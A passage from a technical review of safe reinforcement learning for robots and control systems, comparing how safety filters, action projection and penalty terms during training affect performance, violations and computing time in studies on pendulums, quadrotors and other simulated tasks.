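Once they corrected for these practices, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. They also criticise papers that report a single random seed. They don't name the papers or show the replications, so readers can't check how widespread the problem is, but the practices are easy to look for. In their own pendulum task, every set-up ends an episode as soon as the policy breaks the limit. They also added 5 to the reward at each step so that the policy would not gain by ending an episode early.

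### A 2026 experiment with the opposite result

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, conclude that their safety filter is essential. Their policies choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next decision, up to 0.32 or 0.40 s. Longer intervals reduce communication but leave less time to correct a fall. The filter predicts the tilt at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, a backup controller takes over for the shortest interval, and the policy loses 100 points of reward.

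They trained policies with this filter and penalty, and others with neither. They also tried a penalty without a filter, whose weight rose automatically while the policy kept breaking the limit. All three used DQN, an off-policy algorithm, with three seeds each:

| System | Average interval, filter and penalty (s) | Average interval, neither (s) | Average interval, penalty only (s) | Steps over the tilt threshold, penalty only (%) |
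|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 8 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 35 |

Without the filter and penalty, the policies had to make decisions more often on all three systems. The drone's squared position error, summed over the episode, was also about three times as large. These differences came mainly from training, since the filter intervened in at most 2% of steps when the finished policies ran.

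This part of the result doesn't contradict the docking study, because Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and the penalty together. In the closest docking comparison, between the intervention penalty and plain training, the penalised policies also usually did better. Neither result shows how much the filter adds to a penalty.

The results for the penalty-only policies do conflict with the docking study. These policies chose shorter intervals than the filtered policies, and on two systems they also exceeded the tilt threshold. Haroon and colleagues argue that a penalty makes a policy choose shorter intervals as a precaution, whereas a hard override lets it commit to long ones. However, their adaptive penalty was unstable. By the end of training, the pendulum policies exceeded the threshold in 43% of steps on average, with very large differences between seeds. Hamilton and colleagues used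 a fixed penalty, which may have worked better.

Haroon and colleagues state that the filtered policies have zero violations "by construction" when the filter is on. But their proof covers a combined measure of the whole state, and they acknowledge that the tilt can grow briefly while this measure falls. They report no test of the filtered policies with the filter off. On the three systems, policies trained with SAC almost never triggered the filter, which suggests that they did not depend on it in the conditions tested.

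The two studies also disagree about which algorithm works better. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more than SAC from training with a filter. In the 2026 experiment, PPO failed on the pendulum because it either chose intervals close to the minimum or repeatedly triggered the filter. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to rare, very large penalties, which algorithms that reuse stored records can learn from more easily. The docking penalties were small and suited PPO, so the better algorithm probably depends on the reward.

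A fourth system, a drone moving in three dimensions, was an exception. With SAC and one seed, removing the filter and penalty barely changed the average interval, from 0.302 s to 0.310 s, but roughly doubled the measure of sideways tilt. The penalty-only policy had no violations, and its intervals were as long as the filtered policy's.

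## Quadrotor flight: what each use of the filter in training contributes

The docking study never varied the size of its penalties, and Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and the penalty together. In 2024, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the penalty using a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They trained policies with every combination of three uses of a safety filter, then varied the weight of the penalty. They also flew some of the policies on a real Crazyflie, a small research drone.

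### A filter that plans ahead

The study uses a predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) introduced for reinforcement learning in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The simulated drone has 12 state variables, which makes a control invariant set difficult to compute. A predictive filter needs only a small part of that set, called the terminal set, in which a known controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.

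At each step, the filter uses a model of the machine to search for a plan of *N* actions that ends in the terminal set. Among all such plans, it picks the one whose first action *a*₀ is closest to the policy's proposal *a*:

minimise ‖*a* − *a*₀‖² over all plans *a*₀, …, *a*_(*N*−1)

such that *s*₁, …, *s*_*N* are within the limits and *s*_*N* is in the terminal set

where *s*_*i* is the predicted state after *i* steps. The machine carries out only *a*₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the filter later finds no new plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set if the model is accurate.

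For the cart, the terminal set is standing still in front of the wall. With a plan of five half-second steps, the filter permits accelerations from −4 to −2.86 m/s², the range derived earlier. With four steps, the cart has to stop within 2 s, so the upper limit drops to −3 m/s². With three steps, the filter finds no plan, although the cart could still stop in time. A longer plan makes the filter less restrictive but takes more computation.

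A real drone never follows the model exactly, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the model's largest one-step error and made the filter predict a set of possible states for each step. Every state in the set has to be within the limits. In the simulation, the filter planned 20 steps (0.4 s) ahead.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* builds on a similar idea. Its backup policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, steers the machine into a small terminal set. The control invariant set consists of the states from which the backup policy can do this. The paper reports 100% safety for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables.

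### Three changes to training

The first change is to filter the actions during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO and kept the proposed action in the record.

The second change is the penalty on the squared correction. For the cart, at a weight of 1, it deducts 14.9 for a proposal of +1 and 3.5 for −1. With filtering alone, both proposals become −2.86 and earn the same reward, so the policy would not learn that −1 is better. A fixed deduction for every intervention, as in the docking study, would not distinguish them either. The squared penalty also applies earlier than a penalty for breaking a limit would, since the cart's collision is still a second away.

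Engineers can use this penalty without filtering the actions. The simulator then carries out the proposed action, and the filter only calculates the correction.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that if training combines filtering with the penalty, the best policy never needs a correction. The cart moves the same way whether the policy proposes +1 or −2.86, but proposing +1 adds a penalty of 14.9, and proposing −2.86 adds none. This argument holds for any penalty weight above zero, but the weight matters if training stops well short of the best policy, as it may in practice.

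The third change is to start episodes only in states from which the filter finds a safe plan. This is easy in a simulator, but an engineer can't place a real drone in mid-air at a chosen speed and tilt. *Back to Base* (Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a filter that also returns the robot to a target region by a given time, so it can start the next trial without human help.

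### Results for the eight combinations

The simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight once in 5 s, with 50 actions per second. The reward at each step was e^(−2*d*²), where *d* was the drone's distance in metres from its target position, so perfect tracking would give a return of 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a policy could get a higher return by flying outside that area. There were also limits on speed, tilt and rotation.

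Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each combination with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. The figures below are from their extended abstract, *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*. "Jerkiness" is their measure of how much the commands change from step to step.

| Changes in training | Return, filter on | Jerkiness, filter on | Training steps in violation (%) | Training time per step (ms) |
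|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8 | 2.3 |
| Penalty | 210.0 | 6.6 | 71.6 | 9.8 |
| Safe starts | 213.3 | 23.4 | 73.3 | 4.6 |
| Penalty, safe starts | 210.9 | 6.1 | 67.4 | 12.4 |
| Filtering | 206.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Filtering, penalty | 208.6 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Filtering, safe starts | 211.3 | 10.9 | 0.23 | 11.7 |
| All three | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The first row shows the results for runtime supervision alone. Its violation rate in training is high partly because episodes continued after a violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had tried ending each episode at the first violation, but the unfiltered policies then failed to learn the task.

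Filtering prevented most training violations, and safe starts prevented nearly all of the rest. Without safe starts, some episodes began in states from which the filter could not keep the drone within its limits. The penalty made almost no difference to training violations once the filter was on.

The changes rank differently by return. For each change, four pairs of rows differ only in whether that change was used. Across these pairs, safe starts raised the return by an average of 6.2, compared with 3.2 for the penalty and 1.4 for filtering. Safe starts alone gave a return within a point of that from all three changes together, but they also gave the jerkiest commands of any combination.

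These differences are small compared with each group's standard deviation of 13 to 17. Some of that variation comes from the 100 starting states, which were the same for every policy, so a difference of a few points could still be real. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't test this.

The advantage of safe starts may also come from the choice of test flights. All 100 began in states that the filter had approved, so policies trained with safe starts had practised on the same kind of start. The others had spent part of their training in states that never occurred in the test. Hamilton and colleagues had criticised this practice of giving only the safe method easier starting states. The separate row for safe starts at least shows how much difference they make.

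### Why some training violations remain

Even with all three changes, the drone was outside its limits in 0.22% of training steps, about once every 9 s of flight. The paper attributes this to softened constraints. A predictive filter with strict constraints returns no plan when it can't find a safe one. A softened filter may exceed a limit, but the excess is penalized, so it looks for the plan that exceeds the limit least.

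When the cart is moving at 7.5 m/s and is 6 m from the wall, a strict filter returns nothing. A softened filter returns full braking, which overshoots the wall's position by 1.03 m, less than any other plan. Braking doesn't prevent the collision, but it reduces the speed of impact.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, explain that small deviations from the assumed model can leave a filter without a solution even when the machine starts in a safe state. They propose a softened problem that always has a solution and leads the machine back to states where the strict filter works again.

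The penalty for exceeding a limit should not be purely quadratic, because a quadratic penalty is almost zero just past the limit. As in the racing study, the filter would always allow a small violation in return for a smaller correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add a linear term, which grows at a constant rate from the limit onward. Suppose the cart's filter treats −2.86 as a soft limit and receives a proposal of +1. Raising its output above −2.86 reduces the squared correction at a rate of 2 × 3.86, or about 7.7. If the linear term's weight is higher than that, the output stays at the limit.

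### Return with the filter on and off

For the main comparison, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight of the correction penalty in training with all three changes. They compared these policies with others trained without the filter, from which they deducted a fixed amount for each step outside the limits. Both kinds of policy flew with the filter on and with it off:

| Training | Weight or deduction | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on |
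|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Without filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| Without filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Without filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| All three changes | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| All three changes | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| All three changes | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

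However they were trained, all the policies violated the limits in the test with the filter off, and none did with it on. In this simulation, running the filter during operation was therefore enough on its own for safety, and using it in training only improved how well the drone flew.

That improvement was 6.9% over runtime supervision alone, by the table's values (the paper's text gives 7.3%). Training with a violation penalty but no filter achieved most of it. The best policy trained this way had a return of 210.3, only 1.8% below the best filtered policy, and flew more smoothly. It had no safe starts, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not try adding them. Since safe starts helped the other policies, combining them with the penalty, which needs little computation, might have closed the remaining gap.

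The case for filtering in training is much stronger if violations during training matter. The policies trained with a violation penalty were outside the limits in 67 to 78% of training steps, so they could not have learned on a real drone.

#### Dependence and the penalty weight

The policy that achieved the highest return with the filter on depended on it almost completely. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the policy's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. At a weight of 0.1, the return fell to 11.2, which a drone would get by tracking the path perfectly for less than a quarter of a second and then losing it entirely.

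At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with the filter on and off. This supports the suspicion that some docking policies stayed dependent on the filter because their penalty was too small. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the return with the filter on by only 3.4 points, a small loss for a policy that can usually still follow its path if the filter fails. But the results without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, so some flights must have gone badly.

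A policy can follow its path and still break the limits. With the filter off, violations became less frequent as the weight rose but still occurred even at 100. These violations can't be detected from the return, because the drone earns more when it follows the part of the path that lies outside the permitted area. For the same reason, every policy trained without the filter had a higher return with the filter off than with it on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on in operation, even for policies trained with a correction penalty.

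### The cost in training time

With all three changes, a training step took 11.6 ms instead of 2.3 ms, about five times as long. Most of this time goes to solving the filter's planning problem. Using the penalty alone takes nearly as long as filtering, because the filter has to run to calculate the correction. The same solution can then be used for both the penalty and filtering.

Filtered training needs fewer steps, which offsets part of the added computing time. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the plain policy, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200. If "ten times faster" also refers to steps, filtered training takes about half as much computing time as plain training to produce a reasonable policy, but twice as much to produce a good one.

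The slowdown would matter less when training on a real machine. At 50 actions per second, each step lasts 20 ms with or without the filter, and the filter has to finish within that time to work in operation. Training time then depends on the number of steps, which filtering reduces. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a barrier-function filter can be much faster than a predictive one, but an engineer first has to find a suitable barrier function.

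### Flights with a real drone

For the Crazyflie flights, the researchers trained new policies in a more detailed simulator that includes the drone's own software. They added noise and randomly varied the simulated drone's behaviour so that the policies would also work on the real drone. Each policy then made five flights with the filter on, flying a figure-eight twice in 15 s each time. Perfect tracking would give a return of 375.

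| Training | Weight or deduction | Return | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7 |
| Without filter | 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3 |
| All three changes | 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9 |
| All three changes | 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3 |
| All three changes | 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7 |

Training with all three changes raised the return by up to 20% over using the filter only at runtime, a much larger gain than in the first simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter was more conservative here, so a policy trained without it was less prepared for its corrections.

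Again, the policy trained with the violation penalty but no filter achieved most of the gain, 48 of the 53 points. The paper reports that, compared with this policy, filtered training raised the return by up to 1.5% and jerkiness by 7%, but these figures come from different policies. The filtered policy with the highest return was 39% jerkier, and the one that was only 7% jerkier had a 2% lower return.

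Changing the filter may do more to smooth flight than changing the training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that minimising corrections over ten steps instead of one reduced jerkiness by 80% on the real drone. Filtered training reduced it by at most 35%, though on a different task and with a filter that already looked two steps ahead.

Training violations were also more frequent than in the first simulation, and this time the penalty weight affected them, with the rate falling from 11.9% at a weight of 0.1 to 2.7% at a weight of 10. This is probably because the added noise exceeded what the filter's model allowed for, so safety in training depended partly on the policy's proposed actions. Training was only about 14% slower with the filter, because the detailed simulator took most of the time.

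The paper gives no count of violations for the real flights, so it doesn't show whether the filter kept the drone within its limits. The filter's guarantee was weaker than in simulation because its bound on model error was lower than the largest error on the real drone. That error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations.

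#### Where the filter's model comes from

To collect data for the model used in the real flights, the researchers first flew the real drone with no filter running, using the policies trained without a filter. They could do this because those policies had already learned to fly in a simulator. An engineer training a policy from scratch on a real machine has no such data and needs the filter from the first step.

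Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, count the quadrotor study among the real-world successes of predictive filters, but object that such filters usually rely on engineering models that take a lot of prior knowledge to build. Their filter learns its model during training, using several neural networks that predict the next state. Disagreement between the predictions is taken as a sign of too little data. The filter accepts only plans that stay where the predictions agree well enough, and this region grows as the machine collects data. On simulated benchmarks, they report far fewer safety failures in training than with earlier neural-network filters. Collecting the first data still requires a simple controller that is safe in a small region.

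Wabersich and Zeilinger had already tested a learned model in 2018, on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. At first, the filter had data only from around the hanging position. The policy learned the task in eight episodes without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as its model became more accurate. Fewer corrections during training can therefore mean that the model has improved, even if the policy's proposals are no safer.

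## Projection in the environment or in the network: effects on the gradient

In the quadrotor study, the filter ran inside the simulator, so PPO learned about it only from the states and rewards that followed each correction. An engineer can instead build the projection into the network as its last layer, so that the training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the action after projection. Both designs send the machine the same action for the same proposal, but their gradients differ, so training may arrive at a different policy.

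### The safety layer of 2018

Many later projection layers build on the one that Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) described in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Its monitor predicts a safety signal, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

*c*(*s*′) ≈ *c*(*s*) + *g*(*s*) · *a*

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ the next state and *a* the action. A small neural network outputs *g*(*s*), an estimate of how strongly each part of the action changes the signal. The signal has to stay at or below a ceiling *C*. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the nearest permitted action:

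applied action = *a* − λ*g*,  where λ = max(0, (*c* + *g* · *a* − *C*) / (*g* · *g*))

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C and must not exceed 25 °C. The policy sets the loads *a*₁ and *a*₂ on two groups of servers, which add 0.6 and 0.8 °C per unit of load. The monitor permits every action with 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂ ≤ 1. A proposal of (2, 1) would heat the room to 26 °C, so λ is 1 and the layer applies (1.4, 0.2), which heats it to exactly 25 °C.

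The formula holds if at most one limit is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They added the layer to DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, and ran a test episode after every training episode. With the layer on, no test episode contained a violation in any task, for any of the ten random seeds. They then tried a reward penalty near the walls instead of the layer. They tested six widths for the penalised zone, and every width led to many violations. In the two spaceship tasks, only the policies with the layer learned to reach the target.

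These zeros don't include the data collection for the monitor, which took 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. An episode ended when the ball or spaceship broke a limit, which is harmless only in a simulator.

The layer's main weakness is that it predicts only one step ahead. With a margin of 0.5 m, it would let the cart from the earlier example accelerate at +1 m/s² for the first half-second, because the cart would still be 4.13 m from the wall at the end. In the next interval it would require −3 m/s², which would leave the cart 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 6.5 m/s. These figures assume an exact prediction, but the linear formula predicts no change in distance at zero acceleration, when the cart would actually roll 3.75 m closer.

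Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that machines with inertia need some margin. In a corridor of width 1, a margin of 0.05 was enough for their spaceship, but the cart would need about 7 m. The control-invariant constraints in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoid this problem.

### Two expressions for the policy gradient

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements mathematically and in simulation. The analysis covers algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action for each state. These algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, and change the policy's weights in the direction that raises this estimate.

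With the projection in the environment, the gradient is

∇*J* = E[ ∂*a*/∂θ · ∂*Q*ₑ/∂*a* ]

With the projection in the network, it is

∇*J* = E[ ∂*a*/∂θ · ∂*b*/∂*a* · ∂*Q*ₙ/∂*b* ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the policy's weights, *J* for the total discounted reward that the policy can expect, and ∇*J* for the change in *J* per small change in each weight.
- E is the average over the states *s* that the policy visits.
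- *a* is the action that the policy proposes in state *s*, and ∂*a*/∂θ is its response to the weights.
- *b* is the action after projection. The Jacobian ∂*b*/∂*a* is a matrix that gives the response of each part of *b* to each part of *a*.
- *Q*ₑ(*s*, *a*) is the future reward after the policy proposes *a*, and *Q*ₙ(*s*, *b*) is the future reward after the machine carries out *b*. The critic estimates one or the other.

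Placing the projection in the network adds the factor ∂*b*/∂*a* to the gradient. When the projection is in the environment, the gradient lacks this factor, so the critic has to learn from data how corrections affect the reward.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the gradient is generally biased if an algorithm mixes the two approaches by having the critic rate the applied action while leaving out the projection's Jacobian.

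### Which part of the gradient disappears

For the cart, proposals of +1 and −1 both become −2.86, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the projection is in the network, a small change to a proposal of +1 has no effect on the applied action. The factor ∂*b*/∂*a* is therefore zero, and so is the whole gradient for that state, however good the critic is. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) identified this zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. ConstraintNet avoids it by outputting a weighted average of the range's two end points, because the gradient of that average never reaches zero.

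With two or more actions, only part of the gradient disappears. In the server room, the permitted actions form a half-plane, and *n* = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. For any proposal outside the half-plane, the Jacobian is

∂*b*/∂*a* = *I* − *n* *n*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix. Its rows are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36).

Suppose the policy proposes (2, 1), and the critic estimates that the reward would rise fastest if the applied action moved in the direction (−3, 1). This direction is the sum of (−2.4, 1.8), which runs along the boundary, and (−0.6, −0.8), which points straight into the permitted region. Multiplying by the Jacobian keeps the first part and removes the second. Updates from this state therefore move the proposal parallel to the boundary and leave it one unit outside, even if an action well inside the limits would be better.

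Where two limits meet at a corner, the projection's Jacobian for two actions can be zero, so no gradient is left. A curved boundary also weakens the part of the gradient that runs along it. Lin and colleagues limited the two torques of a simulated robot arm to a circle of radius 0.22. By the formula in Gros and colleagues, projecting a proposed action of length 1 onto that circle keeps only 22% of the gradient along it.

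### How the critic softens the effect

If the projection were in the environment, an exact critic would cause the same loss of gradient. All proposals outside the limits on a given line perpendicular to the half-plane's boundary lead to the same applied action, so the slope of *Q*ₑ along that part of the line is zero.

A learned critic approximates the exact *Q*ₑ, and its errors can help. Suppose the cart's best acceleration is −3.5. The exact *Q*ₑ then decreases as the proposed acceleration rises from −3.5 to −2.86, and is flat above −2.86. A neural network trained on limited data may round off this bend, so its estimate may still slope the right way at a proposal of −2.8. If it does, training moves the proposal back inside the range. At +1, far from the bend, the estimated slope may be close to zero or point the wrong way.

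Markgraf and colleagues conclude that with the projection in the environment, aliasing is harmful only to the extent that the critic is accurate, whereas with the projection in the network, the Jacobian always deletes part of the gradient. But a critic can easily be accurate enough for aliasing to be harmful. In a demonstration with a single state of a simulated quadrotor, they trained a critic on random actions and then updated the policy 50 times. With the projection in the environment, the policy's proposed action ended outside the limits, and projecting it did not give the best safe action. With the projection in the network, the proposed action did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

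### The same optimum, reached differently

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state, is the same in both arrangements. They assume that the safe action set is never empty in the relevant states and that it is convex, so that the nearest safe action is unique. The proof uses the fact that in both cases the policy proposes an action, the projection changes it and the machine responds, in that order, so the rewards are the same whether the projection counts as part of the policy or of the environment.

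Learning can still differ because algorithms rarely find the best policy in tasks with continuous states and actions. They follow the gradient from random starting weights and may stop at a policy that small changes can't improve, though larger ones could, so different gradients can lead to different final policies.

The theorem also does not cover how much a policy depends on the filter. If −2.86 is the best safe acceleration for the cart, a policy that proposes +1 is as optimal as one that proposes −2.86, as long as the projection is on.

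Runtime supervision alone does not share this optimum, because training ignores the projection. Gros and colleagues show that the safe action nearest to the best unrestricted action need not be the best safe action. Suppose the long-term cost of an action in the server room is (*a*₁ − 2)² + 9(*a*₂ − 1)². Without a limit, the best action is (2, 1). The filter changes it to (1.4, 0.2), which has a cost of 6.12, while the best permitted action is about (0.61, 0.79), with a cost of 2.32. The best permitted action lies on the boundary, so training can reach it using the part of the gradient that remains after projection. Aliasing is more harmful when the best action lies inside the limits.

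#### Policies that draw their actions at random

For policies that draw actions from a probability distribution, the gradient has a different form:

∇*J* = E[ *A* · ∂ log π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ ]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability density of proposing *a* in state *s*, and *A* is the advantage, which is how much better the outcome is than expected. Gros and colleagues prove that this gradient is also correct with the projection in the network, if *A* is computed for the applied action and the logarithm for the proposed one. No Jacobian is needed. In the docking study, the corrected records led to the applied action being used in the logarithm too, and PPO learned very badly from them.

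Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, an on-policy algorithm related to PPO, makes the same weight updates whether the projection is part of the environment or part of the network. A2C calculates the advantage from the rewards and from a critic that rates states, not actions, and neither depends on where the projection is placed. Markgraf and colleagues did not extend the proof to PPO.

### Remedies

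#### A penalty in the reward

When the projection is in the environment, the usual remedy, also used in the quadrotor flights, is to subtract the squared correction times a weight *w* from the reward. Proposals of +1 and −1 then no longer receive the same reward. The critic's estimate rises as the proposal moves toward the permitted range, and because it covers future rewards, it also includes the penalties for later corrections.

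This doesn't solve the problem when the projection is in the network. The critic then evaluates the applied action, but its gradient still passes through the projection's Jacobian, which removes the same part of it as before.

#### An extra loss term

Earlier work on projection layers therefore added a term to the policy's loss, such as the squared correction times *w*. The term's gradient reaches the proposal directly. For the proposal (2, 1) at *w* = 1, the term pushes the proposal in the direction (−1.2, −1.6), straight toward the permitted region.

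Markgraf and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the term. It counts only the current correction, not later ones, and it can't push a proposal past the boundary, because both the correction and the push shrink to zero there.

#### A separate critic for penalties

Their own remedy is a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates *P*(*s*, *a*), the discounted sum of the current and all later penalties after a proposal *a*. Training subtracts its gradient from that of the network arrangement:

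∇*J* = E[ ∂*a*/∂θ · ∂*b*/∂*a* · ∂*Q*ₙ/∂*b* ] − E[ ∂*a*/∂θ · ∂*P*/∂*a* ]

The new term contains no Jacobian, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary remains. The term can also push proposals further inside the limits. If the cart's policy proposes −2.86, the filter makes no correction, but half a second later only full braking, at −4, is safe. If the policy then proposes −2.86 again, the filter changes it to −4, which adds a penalty of 1.3 at *w* = 1. If the cart brakes at −4 first, the next limit is −2.42, and a proposal of −2.86 needs no correction. The loss term is the same for both first steps, but the penalty critic can learn that braking harder is better.

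#### Training without a gradient through the projection

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian altogether. In each state, their algorithm

1. projects the policy's proposal onto the safe action set
2. uses the critic's slope at the projected action to find the most promising point in the set
3. sets a target a short way from the projected action toward that point
4. changes the weights to bring the proposal closer to the target.

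For a proposal of +1, the projected action is −2.86. If the critic gives harder braking a higher value, the most promising point is −4, and moving one tenth of the way there from the projected action gives a target of −2.97. The proposal is 3.97 away from this target, so the gradient is far from zero. As in the alternating method from the racing study, the projection only supplies a target.

They also measured the zero-gradient problem directly, on a task where a policy had to distribute 150 bicycles among five hire stations, each with room for 35. With a projection layer called OptLayer, the gradient at the layer's output was never zero, but the gradient that reached the rest of the network was close to zero at most steps, and the policy learned almost nothing.

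On a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on total power, their method had an average return of 6,513 over five seeds, compared with 1,399 for OptLayer and 2,747 for DDPG with projection after the network. Adding a penalty to DDPG with projection raised its return to only 3,065. With their method, only 3% of proposals broke the limit. On the robot arm, however, OptLayer did better than projection after the network, with an average return of −7.3 compared with −11.2.

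The projected version in this comparison is weaker than the environment arrangement of Markgraf and colleagues. Its critic learned only from applied actions, but the algorithm mostly used the critic's slope at proposed actions outside the limits, where the critic had no data. Gros and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch.

### Four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four tasks:

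- balancing a pendulum
- stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane
- steering a point to a goal past three obstacles
- running a battery and a heat pump so that a building stays warm at low cost.

They trained seven policies for each version and tested each policy on ten random seeds. For the remedies, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the TD3 results at the weight with the highest average return. Each cell shows the return, followed by the number of corrections per episode.

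| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Network | Network, loss term | Network, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0 | −13.2 / 0 | −10.5 / 4 | −8.1 / 1 | −7.5 / 17 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194 | −42.8 / 46 | −66.3 / 200 | −49.3 / 193 | −44.3 / 135 |
| Navigation | −34.2 / 84 | −32.7 / 80 | −51.3 / 82 | −26.1 / 44 | −31.0 / 43 |
| Energy | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −26.5 / 23 | −13.6 / 16 | −12.6 / 12 |

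Without a remedy, projecting in the environment did clearly better than projecting in the network on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs with the projection in the network failed to converge, which fits the prediction that aliasing does more harm there.

With a remedy, the network arrangement had the highest return on every task except the quadrotor, where the reward penalty was slightly ahead. The loss term worked best in navigation. The shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, and it does no harm if the term can't push proposals further into the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where safety and performance are more closely aligned.

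Markgraf and colleagues report that on each task at least one of the two network remedies statistically matched or beat the reward penalty. But this compares the best of eight network versions (two remedies with four weights each) with the best of four environment versions, which favours the network. The returns also vary widely. In navigation, the standard deviations are around 20, while the best versions of the two arrangements differ by 6.6.

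Ranking the methods by how often the filter corrected their actions gives a different order. With a reward penalty, the filter hardly ever acted on the pendulum and made far fewer corrections on the quadrotor and energy tasks than with either network remedy. The network remedies led to fewer corrections only in navigation. So the version with the highest return was often not the one that had best learned to propose safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues give no results with the filter off, which would show how much this matters, and none for runtime supervision alone.

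#### Results with A2C

Without a remedy, the two arrangements had exactly the same returns with A2C, as the proof implies. On the pendulum, the average return was −177. A reward penalty raised it to −24.6 at the best weight, and the loss term raised it to about −7 or −8 at every weight. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better than the loss term.

In navigation, every remedy lowered the return. At a weight of 2, the reward penalty increased the corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1, so the policy learned neither to do the task nor to stay within the limits. A2C without a remedy did better on this task than any version of TD3, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the position of the projection.

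The A2C results for the energy task are unreliable. The values for the loss term are identical to those for TD3, which suggests a copying error. The reward penalty and the penalty critic also have different returns, although the paper describes them as equivalent for A2C.

### The cost in computing time

Passing gradients through the projection made TD3 training take 3.6 times as long in navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks. With projection in the environment, the reward penalty added no measurable time. Both arrangements require solving the projection problem at every step, but projection in the network also requires calculating how the solution changes with the proposed action. This calculation takes longest when the constraints are complicated. In navigation, the projection only has to find a point inside a given set of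 actions, while in the other tasks it must ensure that all possible next states lie inside a safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to reduce the extra training time. Dalal and colleagues avoided it with a formula that takes a few multiplications, but the formula needs a linear limit and allows only one active limit at a time. Markgraf and colleagues also used the same settings for every version they compared, and they had tuned those settings for training without a filter. In the time it takes to train one policy on the quadrotor with the projection in the network, an engineer could train about ten with the projection in the environment, using different settings or penalty weights, and keep the best.

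## Whether filtering during training costs performance

A common objection to filtering during training is that a policy can't learn from actions it never carries out, so it may end up worse than one that explored freely. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, write that a monitor built before training "can unnecessarily limit exploration and impede learner performance". They add that the network learns nothing useful when the filter acts, because the applied action doesn't depend on the network. Their method improves the filter as training proceeds. It starts with a simple backup controller that software can prove safe, and trains a network with that controller in place. It then fits a better backup controller to the resulting policy and proves that one safe too. They report better policies than with a fixed filter.

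*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal fixed filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Given enough training, a policy that trains and operates with such a filter can perform as close as desired to the best safe policy.

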